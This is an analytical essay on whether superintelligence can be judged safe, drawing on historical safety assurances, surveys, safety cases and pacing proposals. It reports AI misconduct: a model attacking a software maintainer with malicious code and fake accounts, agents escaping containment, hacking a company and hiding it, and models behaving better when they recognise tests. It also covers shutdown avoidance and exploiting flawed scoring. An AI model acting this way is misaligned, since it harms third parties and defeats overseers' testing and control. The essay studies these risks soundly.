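Superintelligence has little in common with the hazards that experts correctly dismissed. No established theory predicts what such a system would try to do, and there is no natural record of similar systems operating safely. Nobody has shown that every disaster would require a step that something prevents. Superintelligence has more in common with the cases where expert assurances failed, especially resistant weeds and BSE, so the evidence for an assurance of safety today would be weak. It doesn't follow that a disaster is likely, since recombinant DNA also looked dangerous until people tested it.

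In the four cases that held up, most specialists came to agree that the feared harm would not happen, but experts remain far apart on superintelligence and have given no such assurance. Biologists also disagreed about recombinant DNA in 1974, so disagreement alone is not a sign of danger. Within about three years, though, they had new evidence about the E. coli strain K-12, and several of those who had raised the alarm changed their minds.

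### What the surveys asked

The most quoted figures come from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group. The survey asked AI researchers how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered, giving a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large estimates.

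*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and got answers from 0% to 100%. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures. Their answers add little independent evidence, because the models learn from what people have written and their developers shape how they answer.

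Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, was one of about 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take its survey. He declined because he thought many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who already feared disaster, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it asked the extinction question in four versions and got similar answers, with a median of 10% on one and 5% on the rest. This is a good answer to anyone who blames a particular phrase, but it doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because people who reject the whole line of questioning may not respond to any version.

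In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named a threat to humanity's existence, and another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under control. Malicious use, careless use and misinformation were all more common answers. In the same survey, 87% said AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

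These results are compatible with a median of 5%, because O'Donovan and colleagues measured what researchers worried about most, while AI Impacts measured how likely they thought extinction was. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about fraud or unemployment, which she can already see happening.

Few of the people invited took part in either survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts gives 4% for the same survey, which matches the 4,260 responses in the final analysis out of nearly 100,000 invitations. Both surveys predate the models of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced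 systems. Someone who doesn't expect a disaster could still want this if they think one would be bad enough.

A typical risk estimate of 5% is far from a finding of safety, at about 17,000 times the limit of three in a million that Compton supposedly set for the bomb. But the 5% is a survey median, which measures only how worried people are, and no calculation supports it. The safety factor in LA-602 was calculated from physical quantities that Oak Ridge could later measure.

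### Warnings from inside the companies

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports his claim that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. Another Anthropic researcher then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Senior figures in the field supported the warning (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

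Paul Christiano helped invent a standard method of training AI with human feedback and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he opened a series of lectures in Toronto that November by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody could stop them, any more than a private citizen could stop the US military.

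He gave more specific estimates in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply that developers who built it at full speed would have a more than 30% chance of losing control of it. Someone could therefore reach a much lower estimate than Christiano's by expecting superintelligence later or by expecting people to control it better.

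Researchers who resign because they fear a disaster know the systems well, but they are not a representative sample. Those who expect no disaster have little reason to resign, and the press is less likely to cover them.

### Ordinary safeguards or one critical attempt

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will resemble electricity or the internet. Both transformed society, but only over decades, because people had to reorganise their work before they could benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time for familiar safeguards such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and fail-safes.

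They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do great damage only if it has access to something important, and that people normally give a system an important job only after it has done well in lesser ones. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem for developers to work on throughout testing and use. They worry that drastic measures against superintelligence could themselves do harm by concentrating control of AI in a few hands. O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey shows that most AI researchers see the technology in much the same way.

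Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them, so the systems will end up with aims nobody chose. A system much more capable than people would have reason to hide such aims until nobody could stop it. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but in their view the first failure that mattered with superintelligence would kill everyone. They compare the task to building a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs, and expect people to fail on the first critical attempt.

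First attempts sometimes succeed. The Trinity bomb worked the first time, and physicists had correctly calculated that it would not ignite the air. But in both cases they had a good theory of what would happen, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone has one for AI.

The two sides disagree most sharply about where the danger would arise. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks would greatly protect against a system that did harm through its work there, but would help much less against one that became dangerous inside the company that built it. Christiano told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre might be too capable for people to control. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a company can restrict what an unreleased system can reach. This form of containment, like the 1975 assurance about recombinant DNA, depends on people maintaining the restrictions.

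### Predicting what a trained system will want

Developers train a language model by starting with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and repeatedly changing them so that the output scores better, first at predicting text and later at giving answers and completing tasks. They do not write the model's aims into it directly. Alignment means getting the model to pursue the aims its developers intended. The score depends on what the model does, so a model whose aim is to help people and one whose only aim is to score well may behave identically during training but very differently in a situation that training never covered.

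Physicists could use Gamow's formula to estimate how nitrogen would behave at temperatures no laboratory had reached. AI developers have no comparable formula for predicting how a model will behave in new circumstances, so they have to find out by experiment.

Some of the experiments are encouraging. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. On a test that placed the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, their misbehaviour fell to about zero. The training had carried over from giving advice to resisting temptation, which is quite different. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

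In the same study, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. Its score improved, but it did no better on separate audits, so anyone who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

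Lindsey's conclusion is consistent with the successes, because some kinds of training carry over and others do not. But researchers usually don't learn which kinds carry over until after the training. Before relying on a method for superintelligence, they would need to know why it works, because they would be applying it far outside the range in which anyone had tried it.

People who expect trouble have a partial theory, called instrumental convergence. Almost any long-term goal gives a system reason to avoid being shut down and to acquire resources, since both help it achieve the goal. Like the argument that Gressel and other weed scientists made about glyphosate, this theory predicts the direction of the danger but not how fast it will arrive. However, the glyphosate argument rested on natural selection, which biologists had tested for more than a century. Instrumental convergence applies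 only if trained systems persistently pursue long-term goals, and it is uncertain how far they will.

### Evolution and institutions as analogues

Yudkowsky and Soares's best-known analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people use contraception. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten explained the comparison in a comment, saying that knowing what one's creator wanted is different from wanting it oneself. A superintelligence would understand what its developers had intended, but might not care.

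The evolution analogy shows that a selection process can produce a mind with aims other than the one it selected for, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens under supervision. No one supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can at least try to examine a model, notice an unwanted motive and change the training. Dog breeding is arguably a closer match, and it has produced animals that are mostly friendly to people. But breeders had thousands of years to correct their mistakes, and they worked with animals less intelligent than themselves.

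Human institutions offer a more reassuring comparison. A large company or a government can do far more than any individual, and people keep them under rough control with laws, audits, elections and competitors. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society can manage very capable agents without understanding everything inside them. But institutions work at human speed and are made of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, as Coxon did. Institutions are controllable because they depend on human cooperation, and a superintelligence might depend on it much less.

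Cosmic rays gave physicists evidence that colliders were safe, because physicists could count natural collisions more energetic than their own and see that the Moon had survived them. None of these analogues provides similar evidence for superintelligence, since we know of no world that has had superintelligence and survived. They are closer to the comparison between scrapie and BSE, in which nobody had checked the feature that mattered most, whether BSE could infect people.

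### Is there a step that something blocks?

K-12 was so bad at living in people that it could not cause an epidemic, whatever gene it received. Similarly, weak AI systems lack the ability to take over, whatever their goals. This argument fails for superintelligence, which by definition greatly outperforms people at nearly everything. In this respect superintelligence is more like mousepox, which already had most of what it needed to kill before researchers added a gene.

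A takeover would also require the system to attempt it and to have the means. Alignment is supposed to prevent the attempt, but developers cannot yet predict how well it will work. Restricting the system's access is supposed to remove the means, and this barrier is more promising because developers can test it conservatively, by assuming the system is hostile and checking whether it could still cause a disaster. If it could not, the safety argument still holds even if alignment has failed completely.

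But nobody can state the safety margin for limits on a superintelligence. Teller and his colleagues could say that Trinity was more than a million times too weak to heat enough air to ignite the atmosphere. People who set limits on a superintelligence would have to guess what something much smarter than they are might do with the access it had. They could use other AI systems to help, which Narayanan and Kapoor count among the defenders' advantages, but those systems would have to be trustworthy too. AI also needs access to be useful, so the businesses that pay for it will want to loosen the restrictions.

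Ordinary testing cannot provide the margin either. If testers run a model 1,000 times and it never attacks anyone, its true rate of attack could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 attacks in a million uses. Gene therapy developers made a similar mistake when they paid more attention to the risk from one cell than to the risk from millions. Copies of a model also share the same faults, so they might all misbehave in the same circumstances, whereas altered cells became cancerous separately.

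### Testing a system that recognises tests

Companies release new models in a series, so they could in principle learn from each before building the next. An incident in July 2026 shows how useful this can be and why it may not be enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its safeguards against cyberattacks off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI described the case that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and reported that no harm resulted.

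AISI then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although it often said attacking would be harmful when the researchers asked it separately. This counts against the innocent explanation that the model thought the scenario was a game, unless it didn't believe what AISI told it. The result also fits the worry that a system can know what people want without acting on it.

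Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may well have improved, but the lower rate of attack does not establish it, because recognising more tests could also lower the rate. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it thinks nobody is watching and in 1% when it thinks it is in a test. If it recognises half of the tests, the testers will measure a rate of 10.5%. If its successor recognises nine tests out of ten and is otherwise identical, they will measure 2.9%, even though behaviour in ordinary use has not changed.

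In a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano said that models already adjust their behaviour to match what an evaluator appears to be looking for. Nothing in the earlier cases did this; the nitrogen in Oak Ridge's cyclotron, for example, reacted the same way whether or not anyone was taking measurements.

AI researchers do have advantages that the scientists studying BSE lacked. They can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail of the situation, and examine the network's internals as well as its answers. AISI's replays took months, whereas the first human cases of variant CJD appeared about ten years after vets identified BSE in cattle. The incident also revealed a serious fault before anyone came to harm, as Collingridge would have wanted.

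Small steps work only if people can stop or go back. Christiano described a scenario in which AI goes from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months, which would leave little time to learn from one model before the next arrived. He also told Patel that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back, the system might be stolen. According to Gibbs, he said in Toronto that the world might already have reached the point where "our brakes are not good enough". Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the timetable, and if they are right that change takes decades, most of this difficulty disappears.

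### Which way does selection push?

Training changes AI systems much as spraying changes weeds, and in both cases the direction of change matters more than the speed. There is a good argument that the selection pressure on AI is favourable. Customers do not want an assistant that sabotages their work, so companies that sell disobedient models should lose business. Disobedient models would then fare like recombinant K-12, which ordinary bacteria usually outcompeted.

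But developers can reward only what they or their graders notice. If they penalise a model whenever they catch it cheating, training will favour both models that don't cheat and models that cheat undetected. Christiano expects that improving graders and fixing the ways models exploit flawed scoring will help for the next few generations of models. He told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

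A sufficiently capable system might also respond to a safeguard deliberately, which no weed or insect can do. Christiano suggested that it could recruit human allies, or create so much confusion that people could not tell whether an AI, a company or a government was to blame. Regulators managed the Bt crops fairly well because entomologists could work out in advance how insects would adapt and how much land to set aside as refuge, but there is no equivalent calculation for an opponent that can plan.

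### Who makes the assessments?

Companies do much of the testing of their own models and stand to make a great deal of money from them. There are far more independent critics than there were before Trinity, and government bodies such as AISI now test models too. Neither a financial stake nor outside scrutiny reliably separated the earlier successes from the failures, but an assessor's interests still affect which findings need more checking. Lindsey's admission that alignment training often fails to carry over is inconvenient for Anthropic, so readers have less reason to suspect it. The successes that Kutasov and colleagues reported are results the company would like to be true, so outside researchers should try to reproduce them.

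People who issue warnings also have interests. Yudkowsky and Soares have built careers on the danger, and some critics suspect companies of exaggerating it to make their products sound powerful. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt and said that executives and senior researchers tone it down in public. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research if necessary. A slowdown could cost many of them money, which makes the statement hard to dismiss as advertising. But they did not specify in it how large they thought the risk was.

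In a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky compared the candour of LA-602 with that of the Brookhaven review of RHIC. He thought the bomb physicists had written as if they were curious whether the air would burn, while the collider physicists had written public relations. He concluded that scientists could assess such a danger honestly only in secret, because merely asking the question in public now threatened their funding.

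The difference in tone is real. LA-602 ends with a call for more work, while the first version of the Brookhaven review called a limit of one in 10,000 comfortable. But Teller and his colleagues wrote a year after Trinity, when they no longer had to persuade anyone to allow the test. One commenter on Overcoming Bias' *History is always for someone and for some purpose* also doubted that secrecy explained the contrast. Publication also allowed Kent to find the mistake, a large benefit that Yudkowsky's conclusion leaves out. The AISI case is a more hopeful precedent, since a public body took only about three months to describe how its own test went wrong.

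### Could AI follow the path of recombinant DNA?

Some people hope AI will follow the course that began at Asilomar, in which scientists stopped their research, agreed on precautions, gathered evidence and then relaxed the rules. Christiano's proposal is similar. He would stop training larger models now, build the means to slow down later, and then continue with AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Grace studied Asilomar partly to check whether it deserved its reputation as a success. Grace began by comparing it with the preparations for AI safety at the time of the study, including how new the danger was and how interested scientists were in it.

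The resemblance is strongest at the start. In both fields, researchers warned about the dangers of their own work before any accident of the kind they feared had happened.

The resemblance to recombinant DNA is weaker in two respects. In 1974 only a few laboratories could do the feared experiments, and everybody observed the pause. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that every AI company and country is under strong pressure not to slow down alone. Biologists could also test the dangerous step directly, by feeding the K-12 strain of *E. coli* to volunteers and giving altered bacteria to mice. Researchers can run similar experiments on today's models, but they would have to build a superintelligence before they could test one. The same objection applies to testing mirror-image bacteria.

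Expert opinion has also moved in the opposite direction. Fears about recombinant DNA had largely faded within five years of the 1974 letter, but nine years after a 2017 meeting on AI at Asilomar, some of the best-informed people in the field are more frightened than before. An academic who attended that meeting recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that university researchers there disliked speculating about the distant future, because their field had so often promised too much. In October 2026 the same academic went to an event on AI that builds better AI, run by the safety organisation FAR.AI, where most of those present thought the prospect bad and urgent. This is only weak evidence, because people who attend safety events are more worried than most.

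Grace doubts whether the biologists would have stopped if the evidence had stayed worrying but inconclusive. They never faced that choice, because the evidence turned out to be reassuring. The same doubt applies more strongly to AI companies, which have far more money at stake.

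## What would a sound finding that superintelligence is safe contain?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published a one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus ..." and "strong public buy-in". The Statement has 71,390 signatures, according to its website. The signatories include five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

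The signatories did not specify what evidence should persuade the scientists. Judging by the earlier cases, a sound finding would have to cover a particular system under particular restrictions. It would have to show what that system could do if it were hostile, and how wrong the assessors could be before their conclusion failed. Nobody has yet produced such a finding for a superintelligence.

### What would count as consensus?

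"Broad scientific consensus" could mean many things. Most scientists accept that approved GM food is safe, but a small minority denies that there is a consensus. Much of the public is unconvinced, so GM food might have failed the second condition. AI researchers would have to decide whether company employees count toward the consensus, and whether 90% agreement is enough if the other 10% expect extinction.

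"Safely" is just as vague. Scientists could all agree that the risk was one in a thousand and still disagree about whether to accept it. The Statement's second condition helps because it gives the public a say in how much risk to accept. For now the public seems to favour waiting. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% of people in the organisers' own poll agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. A campaign's poll deserves some caution, but the gap is wide.

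Another objection is that the consensus may never come, which would make the prohibition permanent and deprive people of whatever benefits superintelligence might have brought. Researchers cannot test a superintelligence without building one, which the Statement would forbid. This is a serious difficulty, but people can judge an experiment safe in advance if they have a good enough theory. Before the Large Hadron Collider ran, for example, physicists used the ages of white dwarfs to conclude that it would not make dangerous black holes. If no such theory of AI appears, the prohibition would remain because the reason for it would still apply.

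Scientists can agree on something false, as Southwood's group did about BSE. Requiring consensus before allowing a valuable product would also give companies a reason to manufacture agreement, as Monsanto's employees apparently tried to do with the ghostwritten review of Roundup.

### A ban with no exit

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced the bill that day, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban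 on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public and that its level of support was unclear. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Even under a permanent ban, regulators would need safety findings to decide what the ban covers. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. The first includes any AI that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". This is a much lower bar than outperforming everyone at nearly everything, and it might cover systems already on sale. The second includes any AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". To apply that definition, a regulator would have to judge whether a system could take over, the same judgment a safety finding requires.

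### Could anyone calculate a "Compton constant"?

The ignition report suggests a stricter test than consensus, because its authors deliberately overstated the danger and still found a margin of safety. The nearest proposal for AI comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In 2025 he and three of his MIT students recommended that companies calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The news report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* traces the name to Compton's supposed limit of three in a million for the bomb, which it misreports as one in three million.

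Tegmark thinks companies need to do more than say "we feel good about it". PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he calculated the danger from highly advanced AI at 90%. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a method and published their results, this would create political pressure for shared safety rules.

The answer would depend on at least two other probabilities. One is the chance that the system would try to escape control, which depends on the goals it developed in training. The other is the chance that the safeguards would fail if it tried, which depends on its abilities, what it can reach and how well people can monitor it. The calculation would also have to state the period it covers, because a risk of one in a million per day adds up to about one in 2,700 over a year.

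Suppose a company wanted to get the risk of an escape down to three in a million. It might try to show that the chance of an escape attempt was at most one in 1,000, and that the chance of an attempt succeeding was at most three in 1,000. To support the second figure, testers would need to stage about 1,000 escape attempts and see all of them fail. But the attacker in those tests would have to be as capable as the superintelligence, and only the superintelligence itself would be. The first figure would be no easier to support, since a system that recognises tests can behave well in all of them.

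Tegmark and his students studied games in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. Such experiments can show how supervision weakens as the gap in ability grows. Anyone who uses the results to estimate the probability of losing control has to assume that supervising a superintelligence would resemble the games.

Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from. The wide range of estimates supports their argument. Tegmark's 90% is 18 times the median in the AI Impacts survey, and although the two questions differ, most of the gap probably comes from different assumptions. Still, estimating the risk could be useful even if nobody believed the result, because a company that published its assumptions would give critics something specific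 to challenge, as the Brookhaven review did for Kent.

A very low risk estimate could be misleading because the argument behind it might be wrong. Suppose a company calculated a risk of one in a billion, but there was a one in 100 chance that its argument was flawed, in which case the risk would be the survey's median of 5%. The total risk would then be about one in 2,000, roughly 170 times Compton's supposed limit. Collider physicists could reply to a similar calculation that a disaster would remain very unlikely even if their argument failed, but AI companies cannot yet say the same.

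LA-602 gave no probability, so a closer imitation would identify something every takeover needs and show that the system falls far short of it. This might be possible for a system with almost no way to affect the world, such as one that writes mathematical proofs for a simple program, which checks them and shows people only whether each is valid. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry about as much information as 125 characters of text, which leaves little room for persuading anyone or smuggling out instructions. The argument would still require the computer to be truly isolated, and few customers would pay much for such a restricted product.

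### Rules that loosen as evidence arrives

The biologists working on recombinant DNA in the 1970s could not calculate its risk either. NIH imposed strict rules and relaxed them as evidence came in about K-12, the laboratory strain of E. coli used in the research. To follow the same approach, AI developers would need experiments that reveal the hazard without releasing it, and an agreed procedure for changing the rules, which NIH at first lacked. They would also need someone able to enforce the rules. NIH had leverage because it paid for most of the research it regulated, but no funder has similar leverage over the AI companies.

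The evidence could take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Some countries already require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The writer starts with a claim, for example that a model will not cause a catastrophe during three months of use inside the company. She then divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Because a safety case has stated conditions, people can see when it stops applying. This makes it harder to give assurances that go beyond the evidence, as the British government did about beef.

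In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the system would not cause one even if it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The developer of a superintelligence could not use the first argument, and the last would still require showing that the advisers can be trusted.

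Controls have already failed against systems weaker than superintelligence. Axios describes a safety exercise in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. A safety case written before the exercise would presumably have listed that containment as a barrier.

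A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for that type of aircraft. The official review found that they had missed the danger partly because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe. A company that has already decided to release a model could easily write its safety case on the assumption that the model is safe.

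### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed evolving limits on superintelligence in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. AI companies would agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They could raise the limit as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary also called *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of having no limits.

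It does come with a suggested measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued a few days earlier for comparing models by their perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his post at length. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10; at one in five, it is 5. Better models score lower, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity. Pachocki wants companies to stay above it until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

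Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's figures. Kaplan called the measure an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as a limit. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for its results. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to exploit flaws in the scoring.

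A cap on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would miss much of what makes models more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models that anyone can download and found that capability among those with the same perplexity still rose about half as fast as it did among the best such models. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, and companies would probably put more effort into improvements the cap didn't cover.

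Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of how a company could game such a limit. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and his co-authors also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, so that capabilities could jump when someone lifted or broke it. They still support the limit as one part of a wider system, and think a numerical limit is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case.

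They are probably right that an imperfect limit would be better than none. But companies can use perplexity only to decide when to stop and check. Evidence that it is safe to continue would have to come from the milestone, which nobody has defined. Recombinant DNA is also a less comforting comparison than it looks. NIH relaxed its rules mainly because the hazard turned out to be small, whereas OpenAI would relax its limits because safeguards had improved, even though the hazard grew with every step. That is closer to managing Bt crops, where the judgment held only if people kept up their precautions.

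In November, the evaluation group METR warned that the abilities models need for AI research are also "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

Companies have at least shown that they can slow down voluntarily. Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an agent had escaped. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. AISI needed about three months to report on what Claude Mythos 5 had done in a single test, so 14 days may be too short to understand a serious problem.

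### Who could judge?

Somebody has to decide whether a bound, a safety case or a milestone is good enough. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how far specialists agree on a much smaller question, which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by an AI model, four researchers to each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

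At first, the researchers judging the proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After the discussions, they agreed with members of the other pair only 49% of the time. Agreement was higher, at 68%, for revised judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers matched those choices an estimated 77% of the time. A stricter method, which used only cases where another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but covered only 50 of the comparisons.

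The 77% describes the clearest cases. On the full set of proposals, experts hardly agreed at all. The figure does not mean that experts agree about three-quarters of the time on AI safety in general, let alone that three-quarters of them would endorse a particular system.

Haste may explain some of this. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion, and people reviewing a real safety case would have much longer. More time would help with the 17% of disagreements that came from misreading a proposal, but less with the 23% that came from different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave. Resolving those disagreements would take evidence, as it did in the dispute over K-12.

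Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because judges who share a mistake can agree completely and still be wrong. If each comparison had a right answer, and the researchers were equally skilled and made their mistakes independently, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time, and a majority of nine such judges would be wrong only about once in 300 decisions. But the ten researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and people who learn a subject together tend to share blind spots.

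AI judges are not yet reliable. The best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. If AI speeds up AI research, people may have to assess new systems faster without much reliable help from existing ones.

A better panel would include people from outside the field, as the Cambridge review board did, and a separate team with full access to the system and the job of proving it dangerous. Its members would face pressures that the TASTE researchers did not. Nobody's fortune depended on which proposal those researchers preferred, but the panel would be telling a company whether it could use a finished superintelligence that had cost it billions, perhaps while a rival was about to finish its own.
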